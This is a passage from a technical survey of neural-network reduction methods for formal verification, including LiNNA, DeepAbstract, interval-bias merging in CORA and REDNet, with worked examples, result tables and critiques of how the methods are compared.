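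Here i runs over the removed neurons, j over the basis neurons, and w(s,i) is the original weight from i to s. For z₃ = 3z₁ − 3z₂ this gives η = 6, which covers the error of 6d. For the replacement of n₂, it gives η = 3.

A tighter version doesn't need η. The error in a neuron's total is exactly the reduced network's weights times the basis neurons' errors, plus the removed neurons' original weights times their replacement errors. So a can be set to λ times the largest total of absolute incoming weights in the reduced network. When n₁ is replaced with 2n₂ + n₃, ‖W‖ and the corrected η are both 6 for the weights shown, so a would be 12. The tighter version lowers a to 10, because the largest total of incoming weights in the reduced network is 7 + 3 = 10.

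Even a corrected theorem would apply only to inputs for which ε is a valid bound. As with DeepAbstract, activation vectors provide such a bound only for the sampled inputs, where the theorem is unnecessary because running both networks gives the exact difference. The theorem would be useful if ε held throughout a region. Mohr acknowledges that the formal link between the reduced and original networks is still much looser than tests suggest.

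### Using weights instead of activation vectors

LiNNA also has a variant that needs no sample inputs. It represents each neuron by its incoming weights instead of its activation vector, and otherwise chooses the basis and coefficients in the same way. Chau and colleagues built it to compare semantic with syntactic similarity while using linear combinations for both.

If a neuron's incoming weights are a linear combination of other neurons' weights, its weighted sum is the same combination of their weighted sums, but this relation may not hold for the outputs after the ReLU. For example, the neurons ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) have the incoming weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the third weight vector is the sum of the first two. If the inputs are nonnegative, such as pixel intensities, the third output is also the sum of the first two. But if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the third neuron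 outputs 0, while the outputs of the first two add up to 1.

Negative coefficients can make the result worse. The incoming weights of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are 1 and −1, so under the variant each neuron counts as a perfect replacement for the other, with the coefficient −1. The variant would replace ReLU(−x) with −ReLU(x), which is wrong for every x except 0. Bisimulation avoids this because it merges only neurons with equal totals.

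The problem is most severe in layers with few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 50 neurons in the first hidden layer. At most five weight vectors of length five can be linearly independent, so linear combinations of the weight vectors of five well-chosen neurons reproduce the other 45 exactly. The projection error on the weights would therefore be zero even if 45 of the 50 neurons were removed.

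Chau and colleagues write that syntactic abstraction can provide guarantees for any input, which is true of an exact bisimulation. A small projection error on the weights is not enough to give such a guarantee. If the coefficients were all non-negative and the weights and biases matched exactly, the replacement could overestimate the removed neuron but never underestimate it, because the ReLU of a sum is never more than the sum of the ReLUs.

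## How well networks reduced to basis neurons perform

LiNNA's error bound is too loose to show how closely a reduced network follows the original, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments. Chau and colleagues mainly measured test accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly, as LiNNA removed more neurons. They used fully connected networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. They did not use the test images to train the networks or choose the replacements.

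### How many neurons LiNNA can remove

On 3x100 networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, accuracy stays fairly stable until LiNNA has removed about 60% of the neurons (180 of 300). Wider layers allow larger reductions. The table combines results from several of the experiments and adds the average number of neurons left in each hidden layer.

| Network | Dataset | Reduction rate before accuracy falls | Neurons left per layer |
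|---|---|---|---|
| 6x50 | FashionMNIST | 50% | 25 |
| 3x100 | MNIST, FashionMNIST | 60% | 40 |
| 6x200 | FashionMNIST | 70% | 60 |
| 4x400 | MNIST | 80% | 80 |

Each time the width doubles, the number of neurons the network needs grows by only 33% to 60%. The comparison is rough because the networks also differ in depth, and Chau and colleagues do not say how large a loss of accuracy they consider significant.

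Wide networks can still be hard to reduce. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network with three layers of 2,500 neurons did not stay stable up to a 60% reduction. Chau and colleagues attribute this to the size and accuracy of the networks, since fully connected networks are hard to train well on CIFAR-10.

They also varied the number of layers, keeping 100 neurons in each. LiNNA's reduced MNIST networks became slightly more accurate with depth. The error theorem would suggest the opposite, because its bound grows with every layer.

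Two networks with the same accuracy can give different answers. If the original and the reduced network each label 97% of the images correctly, they could disagree on up to 6% of them. The paper does not report how often they disagree, although that would measure more directly how well the reduced network can replace the original.

### Greedy or variance-based, projection or linear programming

LiNNA has two ways to choose the basis neurons and two ways to compute the coefficients. On an MNIST 3x100 network, the average times over all the reduction rates tested were:

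| Choice of basis | Projection | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 47 s | 5,130 s |
| Variance | 1 s | 2 s (text) or 16 s (appendix) |

The figure of 2 seconds is probably a mistake, because the appendix gives a mean of 16.49 seconds and a minimum of 2.42. The documentation of the released code, *LiNNA*, gives about 10 seconds for a sample run at a reduction rate of 30%, which also fits the appendix better.

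Greedy removal with projection preserved the most accuracy at every reduction rate except those close to 90%. Variance with projection took about 1/3,500 of the time of greedy removal with linear programming. It was almost as accurate, and more accurate at high reduction rates. On the CIFAR-10 network, the variance heuristic was slightly more accurate than greedy removal. Chau and colleagues therefore recommend variance with projection and used it in most of the later experiments.

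They report no results for a randomly chosen basis, although the released code includes that option. Projection fits the coefficients to whatever basis is chosen, so even a random one might perform fairly well. Without a comparison to random selection, it is hard to tell how much the variance heuristic contributes to performance.

### Comparison with DeepAbstract and bisimulation

On the MNIST 3x100 network, the greedy and variance-based versions of LiNNA were both more accurate than DeepAbstract at every reduction rate, and DeepAbstract was more accurate than bisimulation. According to Mohr's summary, accuracy holds up to a reduction rate of about 60% for LiNNA, 40% for DeepAbstract and 30% for bisimulation. The methods ranked in the same order on a FashionMNIST 3x100 network. On MNIST networks with at least 400 neurons per layer, LiNNA could remove 80% of the neurons without a significant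 loss of accuracy, and bisimulation could remove 55%. LiNNA was also more accurate than bisimulation on CIFAR-10, though Chau and colleagues could not find suitable values of δ for every reduction rate.

The methods differ much more in running time. The table gives the median time in seconds to reduce an MNIST network.

| Network | LiNNA, greedy | LiNNA, variance | DeepAbstract | Bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
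| 3x100 | 56 | 1.5 | 187 | 1.1 |
| 4x100 | 92 | 1.8 | 336 | 1.3 |
| 5x100 | 120 | 2.2 | 1,142 | 1.4 |
| 6x100 | 166 | 2.6 | 756 | 1.6 |
| 7x100 | 230 | 3.0 | 2,419 | 1.8 |

Bisimulation is the fastest method only on narrow networks, though the paper calls it the fastest. On a 4x200 network, variance-based LiNNA took 1.95 seconds and bisimulation took 2.53. On a 4x500 network, they averaged about 3 and 8.5 seconds, respectively. Bisimulation probably slows down because it compares every pair of neurons in a layer. These differences hardly matter in practice, since verification usually takes far longer than a few seconds.

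DeepAbstract may be faster than the table suggests. Ashok and colleagues used it to reduce a 6x500 network in 53 seconds in 2020, but in Chau and colleagues' experiments it took a median of 756 seconds on the much smaller 6x100 network. Different settings for the clustering or for the search over the number of clusters could explain the difference, which Chau and colleagues do not discuss.

The bisimulation results also need some caution, because Chau and colleagues had to write the program themselves. Prabhakar's definition compares total incoming weights from whole groups of neurons, but their program compares the weights one by one. It can therefore miss some valid merges unless it has already merged the previous layer, and the paper does not specify the order in which layers are merged. The program also picks each group's representative at random. A more careful version might preserve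 more accuracy, though probably not enough to close a gap of 25 or 30 percentage points.

### Activation vectors or weights

Chau and colleagues ran four methods, including LiNNA's weight-based variant, on an MNIST 5x100 network to separate the effect of comparing activation vectors from that of using linear combinations.

| Neurons compared by | Single representative | Linear combination |
|---|---|---|
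| Activation vectors | DeepAbstract | LiNNA |
| Weights | Bisimulation | LiNNA, weight-based variant |

The two methods that use activation vectors were generally more accurate than the two that use weights. The clearest evidence comes from comparing the two versions of LiNNA, which differ only in the vectors they use. DeepAbstract and bisimulation also use different clustering algorithms, so activation vectors may not be the only reason for their difference in accuracy.

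Linear combinations of weights were more accurate than bisimulation at high reduction rates, but less accurate at low ones. This makes sense because at low rates bisimulation merges only neurons with nearly equal weights, and ReLU never increases the difference between their weighted sums, whereas it can increase the error of a linear combination.

The accuracy test favours activation vectors, however, because the test images resemble the samples that LiNNA used to choose its replacements. Chau and colleagues acknowledge that the activation-based methods rely on this resemblance. Weight-based methods are supposed to do better on unfamiliar inputs, and accuracy on ordinary test images is weak evidence of how they perform there. A test on noisy images, or on images from another source, would have been more informative.

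### Removing too many neurons and restoring some

Refinement, which restores some neurons after a reduction, can produce a more accurate network than a smaller reduction would. Chau and colleagues reduced the MNIST 5x100 network by between 20% and 90%, then restored 10% of the original neurons. For example, they cut the network from 500 neurons to 50, restored 50, and compared the result with a network that LiNNA had cut directly to 100. The restored network was more accurate than the direct cut when they used the difference-guided rule, which restores the neuron whose value differs most from its replacement's. The gradient-guided and look-ahead rules performed about equally well, but neither showed this advantage.

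Chau and colleagues explain the gain by noting that refinement can adapt to the inputs it is given, while LiNNA chooses the basis using training images. They do not say where the inputs for refinement came from. If those inputs were test images, the comparison was unfair, because the refined networks had already adapted to some of the images used to measure their accuracy.

In a second experiment, they halved the number of neurons in four MNIST networks and collected 1,000 images per network that the reduced version labelled differently from the original. For each image, they counted how many neurons each rule had to restore to recover the original label. Look-ahead needed a median of one or two. The gradient-guided rule needed noticeably more, and the difference-guided rule needed the most.

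Look-ahead was also the slowest, with a median of 1.1 to 2.4 seconds per image, depending on the network. The medians were 0.05 to 0.08 seconds for the gradient-guided rule and 0.02 to 0.03 for the difference-guided one. (The averages are higher, at about 4 seconds for look-ahead, but a few runs took hours, and Chau and colleagues blame at least one of these on the machine.)

Look-ahead restored mostly neurons in the first hidden layer, whose errors pass through all the later layers. It needed to restore the fewest neurons to correct individual images, but the difference-guided rule led to better test accuracy. One likely reason is that look-ahead picks the neuron that best corrects a single image, which may do little for other images. A large gap between a neuron's value and its replacement's on one image shows that the replacement fits badly, so restoring that neuron may help on many images.

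### Errors on unseen images

To check whether individual neurons stay close to their replacements, Chau and colleagues divided each removed neuron's error on a test image by that neuron's largest error on the training images used for the reduction. A ratio above 1 means the neuron differed more from its replacement on the test image than on any of those training images.

On a 3x100 MNIST network reduced by 30%, some neurons had a ratio above 1 on at least one test image, but the geometric mean of each neuron's ratios over 100 images was very small. The largest ratios rose steadily with the reduction rate, but even at 90% the geometric mean stayed below 0.3 in all cases but one. The ratios were most stable in the first hidden layer and least stable in the last.

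The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers, can make the results look better than they are because a single tiny ratio can pull it down. The ratios 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.0001 have a geometric mean of 0.11, although three of the four are above the limit and their ordinary average is 0.90. The ratio also hides some of the damage at high reduction rates, because it can stay the same when removing more neurons increases the errors on both the training and the test images.

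The paper's introduction describes the error on unseen data as "always closely bounded" by the error on the data used for the reduction. This may fairly describe these test images, but it is not a bound on the error for perturbed images.

### Verification and later work

None of these experiments verifies a property. Chau and colleagues describe LiNNA as "orthogonal to verification", meaning one could combine it with an existing verifier, and they do not compare it with any. They also leave out Elboher and colleagues' method, which builds the property into the network. A comparison would have required connecting LiNNA to a verifier such as DeepPoly, and they argue that the result would have depended mostly on the verifiers.

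The accuracy results don't show whether proofs about a reduced network also hold for the original, because DeepAbstract's proofs stopped carrying over at reduction rates that barely affected accuracy. LiNNA's replacements are more accurate than DeepAbstract's, so its proofs might carry over at higher rates, but nobody appears to have measured this.

As of late 2026, there seems to be no published replication of the LiNNA experiments and no verifier that uses the method. LiVe Lab, which developed the method, lists no later paper on network abstraction. The open tasks listed in Mohr's dissertation include a tighter formal link between the original and reduced networks, a way to use Elboher and colleagues' distinction between neurons that raise the output and neurons that lower it, and a comparison with compression methods. The missing comparison is important because, without a usable guarantee,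 LiNNA is in effect a compression method, and other such methods might remove as many neurons at the same accuracy.

Refinement loops choose each step using only the latest spurious counterexample, so they can make a series of bad choices. To address this, Mukhopadhyay, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Learning DNN Abstractions using Gradient Descent*, describe the reduced network with continuous parameters and use gradient descent to search for good values. Their method also allows more general reduced networks than earlier techniques could express.

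*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges neurons in networks embedded in optimisation problems. Like DeepAbstract, it runs the network on a batch of sample inputs, but it compares the neurons' outputs by cosine similarity after subtracting each neuron's average. It can merge two neurons if this similarity is high enough and they are active on nearly the same inputs. Scaling a neuron's output does not change its cosine similarity to other neurons, so ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x) count as a perfect match. LiNNA also detects when one neuron's output is a multiple of another's, but it can replace a neuron with a combination of several others, while the newer method only merges pairs.

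## Merging neurons for one set of inputs

DeepAbstract and LiNNA use sample inputs to choose which neurons to remove, so they have no valid limit on the error for other inputs. Ladner and Althoff instead bound every neuron's value over the whole input set being verified. They remove neurons that barely vary on that set, and the reduced network accounts for every value the removed neurons could take. A proof about the reduced network then holds for the original, but only on that input set. The method is part of the verifier CORA and works with any activation function that acts on each neuron separately, such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. The paper went through several versions between 2023 and its peer-reviewed publication in June 2025, and the results below are from 2024.

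### Replacing neurons with their ranges

Suppose two neurons in a sigmoid layer stay within these ranges for every input in the set:

a: 0.98 to 1.00
b: 0.97 to 0.99

A neuron in the next layer receives a with weight 2 and b with weight −1. The term 2a lies between 1.96 and 2.00, and −b lies between −0.99 and −0.97, so together they contribute between 0.97 and 1.03. The method deletes a and b and adds the interval [0.97, 1.03] to the next neuron's bias. It does the same for every other neuron in the next layer, using that neuron's own weights. In general, removing neurons with ranges [lᵢ, uᵢ] and outgoing weights wᵢ changes a bias b to

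b + Σᵢ wᵢ[lᵢ, uᵢ]

The reduced network has a set of possible outputs for each input, one for every choice of biases from the intervals. This set always includes the original network's output. For any input, 2a − b equals some number between 0.97 and 1.03, and choosing that number as the contribution to the bias gives the next neuron exactly its original total. The same argument works for each later layer. So if none of the possible outputs is forbidden, the original output isn't either.

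The intervals lose the relation between a and b. Suppose both rise together, with a = 0.98 + 0.02t and b = 0.97 + 0.02t for some t between 0 and 1. Then 2a − b = 0.99 + 0.02t, which varies by only 0.02, but its interval is 0.06 wide. The intervals also lose relations between neurons in the next layer. If two of them each receive a with weight 1, a cancels in their difference. In the reduced network, each has its own bias interval from 0.98 to 1.00, so the difference can be off by 0.02 in either direction.

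Before merging neurons, Ladner and Althoff sort them into buckets. A bucket with centre y and tolerance δ holds the neurons whose whole range lies between y − δ and y + δ. With y = 0.985 and δ = 0.015, a and b share a bucket. Static buckets are centred on the values where the activation function levels off, which are 0 and 1 for sigmoid, −1 and 1 for tanh, and 0 for ReLU. Dynamic buckets are centred on the midpoints of the neurons' own ranges, and the method uses one only if it contains at least two neurons.

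But the centre y does not appear in the formula for the new bias. Each removed neuron contributes only its own range, so the neurons in a bucket do not need to resemble each other. Removing a neuron that stays between 0.50 and 0.52 adds no more error when it is alone in its bucket than when ten others have the same range. Dropping the requirement of at least two neurons per bucket would therefore let the method remove more neurons at the same tolerance.

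The interval method needs neurons that are nearly constant on the input set, whereas DeepAbstract looks for neurons that are nearly equal to each other. For example, two neurons might both vary between 0.2 and 0.8 but never differ by more than 0.01. One could then replace the other with little error, but the interval method has to keep both unless its tolerance is at least 0.3.

The convolutional method of Ostrovsky and colleagues also replaces neurons with their bounds, but it keeps each one as a free input shared by all the neurons in the next layer. Adding the ranges to the biases avoids these inputs but treats each neuron in the next layer separately. Removing a whole layer this way leaves only the biases of the next layer and gives the same result as interval arithmetic. Removing nothing gives the ordinary zonotope analysis. The share of neurons removed determines where the analysis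 falls between the two.

### Finding the neurons before analysing them

To know which neurons to remove, the method needs their ranges. Computing these with zonotopes would mean doing the expensive work on the full layer first, which is what the reduction is supposed to avoid. Ladner and Althoff therefore look one layer ahead with interval arithmetic:

1. Put a box around the zonotope that describes the current layer.
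2. Pass the box through the next layer's weights and activation function to get a range for each neuron.
3. Sort the neurons into buckets and remove those that fall into one.
4. Pass the zonotope itself through what is left of the layer, and repeat.

The look-ahead takes little computation because it uses a box, which has only two bounds per neuron. Propagating a zonotope requires multiplying the layer's weights by every noise term. An MNIST image with a separate noise term per pixel has 784 terms, so the look-ahead takes several hundred times less computation than propagating the zonotope.

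The ranges, which Ladner and Althoff describe as tight because the look-ahead covers only one layer, are tight for the box but not always for the zonotope inside it. For example, if two neurons u and v are always equal and range from 0 to 1, then ReLU(u − v) is always 0. The box also contains points where u and v differ, so the look-ahead gives a range from 0 to 1 and the method keeps a neuron it could have removed. Such errors cannot make the method unsound or add much to the bias intervals, because a removed neuron's range is at most 2δ wide.

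A suitable tolerance is hard to guess, so the method searches for one. Given a target share of neurons to keep, it multiplies the tolerance by ten until enough neurons fall into buckets, then narrows it down by repeated halving. An outer loop sets the target, starting with a very small network and keeping more neurons each time the proof fails, until it reaches the original network. This is a form of refinement, but unlike the loop of Elboher and colleagues, it does not use counterexamples to decide which neurons to restore. Easy images need only the smallest network, but for hard ones the method also spends time on every failed attempt. For one difficult image of a 6, with r = 0.01, the proof succeeded once the network kept 30% of its neurons.

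### Results on image networks

Ladner and Althoff tested fully connected MNIST networks with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons, on 100 correctly classified images with r = 0.01. With a fixed tolerance of 0.01, the method removed 85% to 95% of the neurons, depending on the network, and still proved every image robust. More neurons remained in the early layers than in the later ones.

CORA's reported reduction rates are also about the same as those DeepAbstract reached without a formal guarantee, on networks of the same kind with r = 0.001. This is an improvement for anyone who needs a proof, but the two reductions are not equivalent, because DeepAbstract builds one network for all images, while CORA builds a new one for each image and has to find only the neurons that matter for that image.

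In a convolutional sigmoid network, almost no neurons fell into static buckets, but a large share fell into dynamic ones. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to neighbouring pixels, which often have similar colours and so produce similar neuron values. Given the formula for the bias, a simpler explanation is that many neurons have narrow ranges that are not close to 0 or 1, which only dynamic buckets can accept. On three CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional layers each, the automatic version removed about 90% of the neurons at r = 0.01.

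The method can also shrink the input. It adds a first layer that copies the image unchanged, then removes neurons from that layer in the usual way. On a convolutional MNIST network with sigmoid activations, an average of 28 of the 784 input neurons remained. The zonotope then starts with far fewer noise terms, and the average time fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. Most pixels enter the analysis as intervals, so the first layers lose much of the precision that zonotopes provide. The paper does not report how many images this version verified in the timing comparison.

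### Most of the removed ReLU neurons were inactive

One experiment varied the tolerance on two 6x200 MNIST networks, one with sigmoid activations and one with ReLU, using static buckets for both. The table gives some of the results, converted to the share of neurons removed. "Still proved" is the number of images proved with the reduced network as a percentage of those proved with the original.

| Radius r | Tolerance δ | Sigmoid, removed | Sigmoid, still proved | ReLU, removed | ReLU, still proved |
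|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 76% | 69% | 45% | 76% |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 63% | 99% | 45% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.001 | 49% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.0001 | 36% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 87% | 98% | 69% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 72% | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 55% | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 41% | 100% | 71% | 100% |

The tolerance controls how many neurons are removed from the sigmoid network but has little effect on the number removed from the ReLU network. For the ReLU network at r = 0.005, raising the tolerance a thousandfold removes about one more neuron in a hundred and loses a quarter of the proofs. Ladner and Althoff explain that most of the removed ReLU neurons have a negative total for every input in the set, so they always output exactly 0 and fall into the bucket at any tolerance. At r = 0.001, the largest tolerance removes slightly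 fewer neurons than the others, because the errors it adds in early layers widen the ranges in later layers, where fewer neurons then stay within their buckets.

The static buckets are partly responsible. ReLU has only one, centred at 0, so a neuron that stays between 3.00 and 3.01 is never merged, although merging it would add little error. The experiment doesn't show how dynamic buckets would perform on this network.

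Removing inactive neurons makes no bound tighter and saves no cases, because these neurons cause no error in the original analysis and a branch-and-bound verifier never splits on them. It does save arithmetic, because the verifier no longer has to multiply by their rows and columns in the weight matrices. If 45% of the neurons are removed from each of two neighbouring layers, the matrix between them shrinks to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, of its original size. A verifier could get much of this saving without building a new network, by running the same look-ahead and skipping the inactive neurons.

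### Removing stable neurons exactly

Active neurons can also be removed without any error. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, remove both kinds of stable ReLU neuron, inactive and active. Their tool, REDNet, finds them with CROWN's bounds. Deciding for certain whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard, but loose bounds only make the tool leave some stable neurons in place.

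An active ReLU is just part of a linear function, and several linear functions can collapse into one. In the paper's example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and a hidden layer has five neurons. One is inactive, three are active, and one, z, is unstable. After substituting the totals of the active neurons, the two outputs are

y₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 − z
y₂ = 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 + z

The outputs now depend directly on the inputs through connections that skip a layer, which many verifiers do not accept. REDNet therefore carries the linear parts through the hidden layer in two new neurons, one per output. The second part, 3x₁ + x₂ + 7, is never below 3, so ReLU does not change it. The first can fall to −1, so REDNet adds 1 to it before the ReLU and subtracts 1 afterwards. The layer now has three neurons instead of five, and the outputs are the same for every input in the set.

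REDNet replaces a layer's active neurons, however many there are, with at most one neuron for each neuron in the next layer. It therefore works backwards from the output layer, which is usually small. The number of replacements still grows towards the input, because each layer may need one for every neuron that remains in the next. If each of six hidden layers has 20 unstable neurons and the network has ten outputs, the last hidden layer keeps up to 30 neurons, the one before it up to 50, and the first up to 130.

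Zhong and colleagues reduced 12 networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by a factor of 10.6 on average. The largest network shrank from 286,820 ReLU neurons to about 7,200 in 3.5 seconds. A 6x256 MNIST network shrank by only 35%, from 1,536 neurons to 992, although Ladner and Althoff removed at least 85% of the neurons from a network of that shape. The difference is probably due to the input sets. Zhong and colleagues used verification problems that took α,β-CROWN 100 seconds each on average, which suggests a larger radius and many more unstable neurons.

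They then ran three verifiers on the original and reduced networks: α,β-CROWN, PRIMA, and VeriNet, a branch-and-bound verifier that came second in the 2021 competition. They left out questions with known counterexamples. The last two columns show the total number of proofs across all the networks tested.

| Verifier | Average speed-up | Proofs, original networks | Proofs, reduced networks |
|---|---|---|---|
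| α,β-CROWN | 1.52 | 335 | 346 |
| VeriNet | 1.65 | 81 | 102 |
| PRIMA | 1.99 | 61 | 98 |

VeriNet and PRIMA gained proofs for different reasons. Of VeriNet's 21 additional proofs, 18 are for two networks that it could not read in their original form. It could read the reduced versions because REDNet rewrites every network as a plain sequence of fully connected layers. Of PRIMA's 37 additional proofs, 21 are for the two CIFAR-100 networks, where it had run out of time on every question before the reduction. PRIMA's average speed-up also depends on two networks where it ran about five times as fast. On the other seven networks whose times can be compared, the factor was between 0.8 and 1.3.

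A tenfold reduction in size thus made the strongest verifier only one and a half times as fast. REDNet keeps every neuron that the bounds show as unstable, so it does not reduce the number of neurons on which a verifier may have to split. It only makes each case cheaper to compute. Zhong and colleagues give further reasons why the gain varies:

- PRIMA uses DeepPoly, whose running time grows with the cube of the layer width. α,β-CROWN spends more of its time on bounds for the outputs alone, so the number of hidden neurons matters less.
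- Convolutional layers have few weights and run quickly, and REDNet turns them into fully connected ones.
- Branching heuristics depend on the structure of the network, so they may split the reduced network in a different order.

The speed-up grows with network size. For α,β-CROWN, it was a factor of 1.12 on the 6x256 network and 2.52 on the largest network, and averaged 1.94 on networks with more than 40,000 ReLU neurons.

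REDNet is a useful baseline for the interval method because it removes all the neurons that can be removed without losing precision. Removing any more with the interval method introduces an error. On ReLU networks with static buckets, the interval method appears to remove only a small share of additional neurons. Sigmoid networks have no exactly stable neurons, so of the two methods only the interval method can reduce them. Ladner and Althoff do not compare the two in experiments. The methods could also be combined by first removing the stable neurons exactly and then replacing nearly constant ones with intervals.

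### Reusing a reduced network on smaller sets

If a neuron stays within a range on the whole input set, it stays within that range on every part of the set. A verifier that splits the input set can therefore build the reduced network once and use it for all the pieces. Ladner and Althoff tried this on one ACAS Xu property, repeatedly splitting the input set along the dimension that affects the output most. The reduced network kept 61% of the neurons, and the average verification time over ten runs fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds, counting the time to build the reduced network.

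If the removed neurons vary at all, the bias intervals in a reused reduction keep the width they had on the full set, however small the pieces become. In the example with a and b, the contribution still ranges from 0.97 to 1.03 even when the piece is a single input. If a proof fails because of that 0.06, further splitting won't fix it, so a verifier that is complete on the original network loses its completeness. To avoid this, it would have to restore neurons or reduce the network again for the smaller piece. Inactive neurons don't have this problem because their range is exactly 0. More neurons are inactive on a smaller piece, so a new reduction would also remove more of them.

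The same idea applies to a network that steers a machine and runs at every time step. In one benchmark, the task is to prove that a network keeps a drone at a given altitude. The drone's possible states hardly change once it has settled, so Ladner and Althoff took the set of states after four seconds, enlarged it by a factor of 1.5 and built one reduced network for it. They could use this network in 60% of the remaining steps. Whenever the drone's possible states left the enlarged set, the verifier used the original network for one step. The resulting set of states was only slightly larger than if the verifier had used the original network at every step.

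### Certificates for reduced networks

Verifiers have bugs, so their results can be wrong. If a verifier reports that a property is false, anyone can check this by running the network on the counterexample. For a property it reports as true, the verifier can write out a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate and much simpler program can check. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues note in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that these certificates tend to be extremely large. Marabou, for example, records a tree with a branch for every case split.

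Certificates already work well for binarized networks. Each value in these networks is limited to two options, so questions about the networks can be translated into logic. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) produced fully certified answers to 99% of their yes-or-no questions, compared with 62% for the best earlier method.

If a verifier checks a reduced network, a certificate for that network says nothing about the original. In their 2025 work on proof production, Elboher and colleagues therefore combine two certificates:

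- The reduced network meets the requirement.
- If the reduced network meets the requirement, so does the original.

Together, the two parts imply that the original network meets the requirement. They are independent, so any verifier that writes certificates can supply the first, and any reduction method with suitable rules can supply the second. Elboher and colleagues work out the details for Marabou and the interval method in CORA.

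The second certificate follows the reduction one layer at a time, listing the neurons removed from each layer. The checker confirms that the other weights are unchanged, that the ranges of the removed neurons follow from interval arithmetic, and that each new bias interval equals those ranges multiplied by the outgoing weights. Each step can only add possible outputs, so the outputs of the final network include those of the original. The checker does not have to search for neurons to remove, and it can use exact arithmetic, which would slow down a verifier too much.

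The first certificate needs a small change because Marabou requires each bias to be a single number. One option is to bound a neuron's total with two inequalities, one for each end of the bias interval. The other is to add an input variable that can take any value in the interval and feeds only that neuron.

The paper's illustration contains the kind of mistake a checker would catch. Three removed neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and the outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5, so the output's bias interval should be [−0.55, −0.45]. The paper computes this correctly but then gives Marabou the interval [−0.05, 0.45], which is the range it derived for the output. At the centre of the input set, the original network outputs 0.2 but the network with the wrong interval outputs at least 0.6, so a proof about the latter would not apply to the original.

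The procedure first verifies the reduced network with any verifier, refining the network after each spurious counterexample. It produces the two certificates only once a proof succeeds, which avoids writing certificates that turn out to be useless. Elboher and colleagues expect smaller networks to give smaller certificates, but they present the method as work in progress and have not yet implemented it or measured the sizes. How much smaller the certificates get probably depends on which neurons are removed. Removing inactive neurons would shorten the record of each case but leave the number of cases the same. Removing unstable neurons with narrow ranges could cut whole branches from the tree, as long as the wider biases don't make the verifier split more often elsewhere.

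## How the methods are compared

Papers on network reduction measure success in different ways, and few of them test against a strong current verifier. An annual competition compares verifiers that keep the original network, using the same questions and comparable hardware. These two sets of results barely overlap, so it is hard to rank bound propagation against merging.

### Measures that do not line up

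The term "reduction rate" has two opposite meanings. Ashok et al. and Chau et al. use it for the share of neurons removed, while Ladner and Althoff use it for the share that remains. A network cut from 600 neurons to 150 therefore has a reduction rate of 75% under the first definition and 25% under the second. Zhong et al. would report the same cut as a factor of 4.

Papers also differ in how they count neurons. Elboher and colleagues start merging from a network already enlarged by copied neurons, while Manino and colleagues count only ReLUs. Some methods build a reduced network for a single image and others build one for all images, so their reduction rates aren't comparable either.

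Accuracy on test images is a poor predictor of how many properties a method can prove, as DeepAbstract's results showed. The width of the output range, which Manino and colleagues measure, is closer to what a verifier needs, but whether a range is narrow enough depends on how strict the requirement is.

Running times are easy to misread. The times that Elboher and colleagues report exclude building and refining the reduced network. Averaging over solved questions can also make the better method look slower. Suppose verifier A solves ten questions in 10 seconds each, while verifier B solves the same ten in 5 seconds each and five harder ones in 200 seconds each. B is faster on the shared questions and solves more, but its average is 70 seconds and A's is 10. A cactus plot avoids this problem by showing how many questions each verifier solves within a given time.

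The table summarises the main comparisons. The last column gives the methods or verifiers that each paper used for comparison.

| Method | Guarantee | Test networks | Measure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | Proof for one input set | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Images proved, time | AI2, DeepZ, Fast-Lin |
| Merging with refinement (Elboher and colleagues) | Proof that one output stays below a limit | ACAS Xu | Questions solved in 20 hours, Marabou's time | Marabou |
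| NARv | Same | ACAS Xu, MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Questions solved in 1 or 10 hours | Marabou, Planet, the 2020 merging method |
| Cutting connections (Ostrovsky and colleagues) | Proof for one input set | Convolutional MNIST | Questions solved in 1 hour | Marabou |
| GINNACER | Valid bounds for all inputs, exact at one point | ACAS Xu, MNIST, sounds, photographs | Width of output range | Interval networks, the 2020 merging rule, Fast-Lin |
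| DeepAbstract | None that holds as published | MNIST | Accuracy, images proved | DeepPoly on the original |
| LiNNA | No usable bound beyond the samples | MNIST, CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST | Accuracy, time to reduce | DeepAbstract, bisimulation |
| Interval biases (Ladner and Althoff) | Proof for one input set | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ACAS Xu | Neurons left, images proved, time | CORA on the original |
| REDNet | Same outputs on one input set | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Proofs, time | α,β-CROWN, VeriNet, PRIMA on the original |

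Results from different rows can't be combined to rank the methods. LiNNA preserves more accuracy than DeepAbstract, and NARv solves more questions than plain Marabou, but these results don't show how LiNNA compares with NARv. Even when two papers use networks of the same shape, the trained weights differ. Training alone can make a network much easier or harder to verify, which is why the competition's 7x250 networks come in versions trained by three different methods.

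The baseline's age is another problem. The 2020 merging method and plain Marabou each had 20 hours per ACAS Xu question and left many of the harder ones unanswered. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools each solved all the competition's ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The hardware was different and the questions may not fully overlap, but the limit was about 600 times shorter. A method that improves on the 2020 version of Marabou may therefore not improve on any verifier that people would choose today.

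### What a fair test would require

A fair test would change only the reduction method and keep everything else the same:

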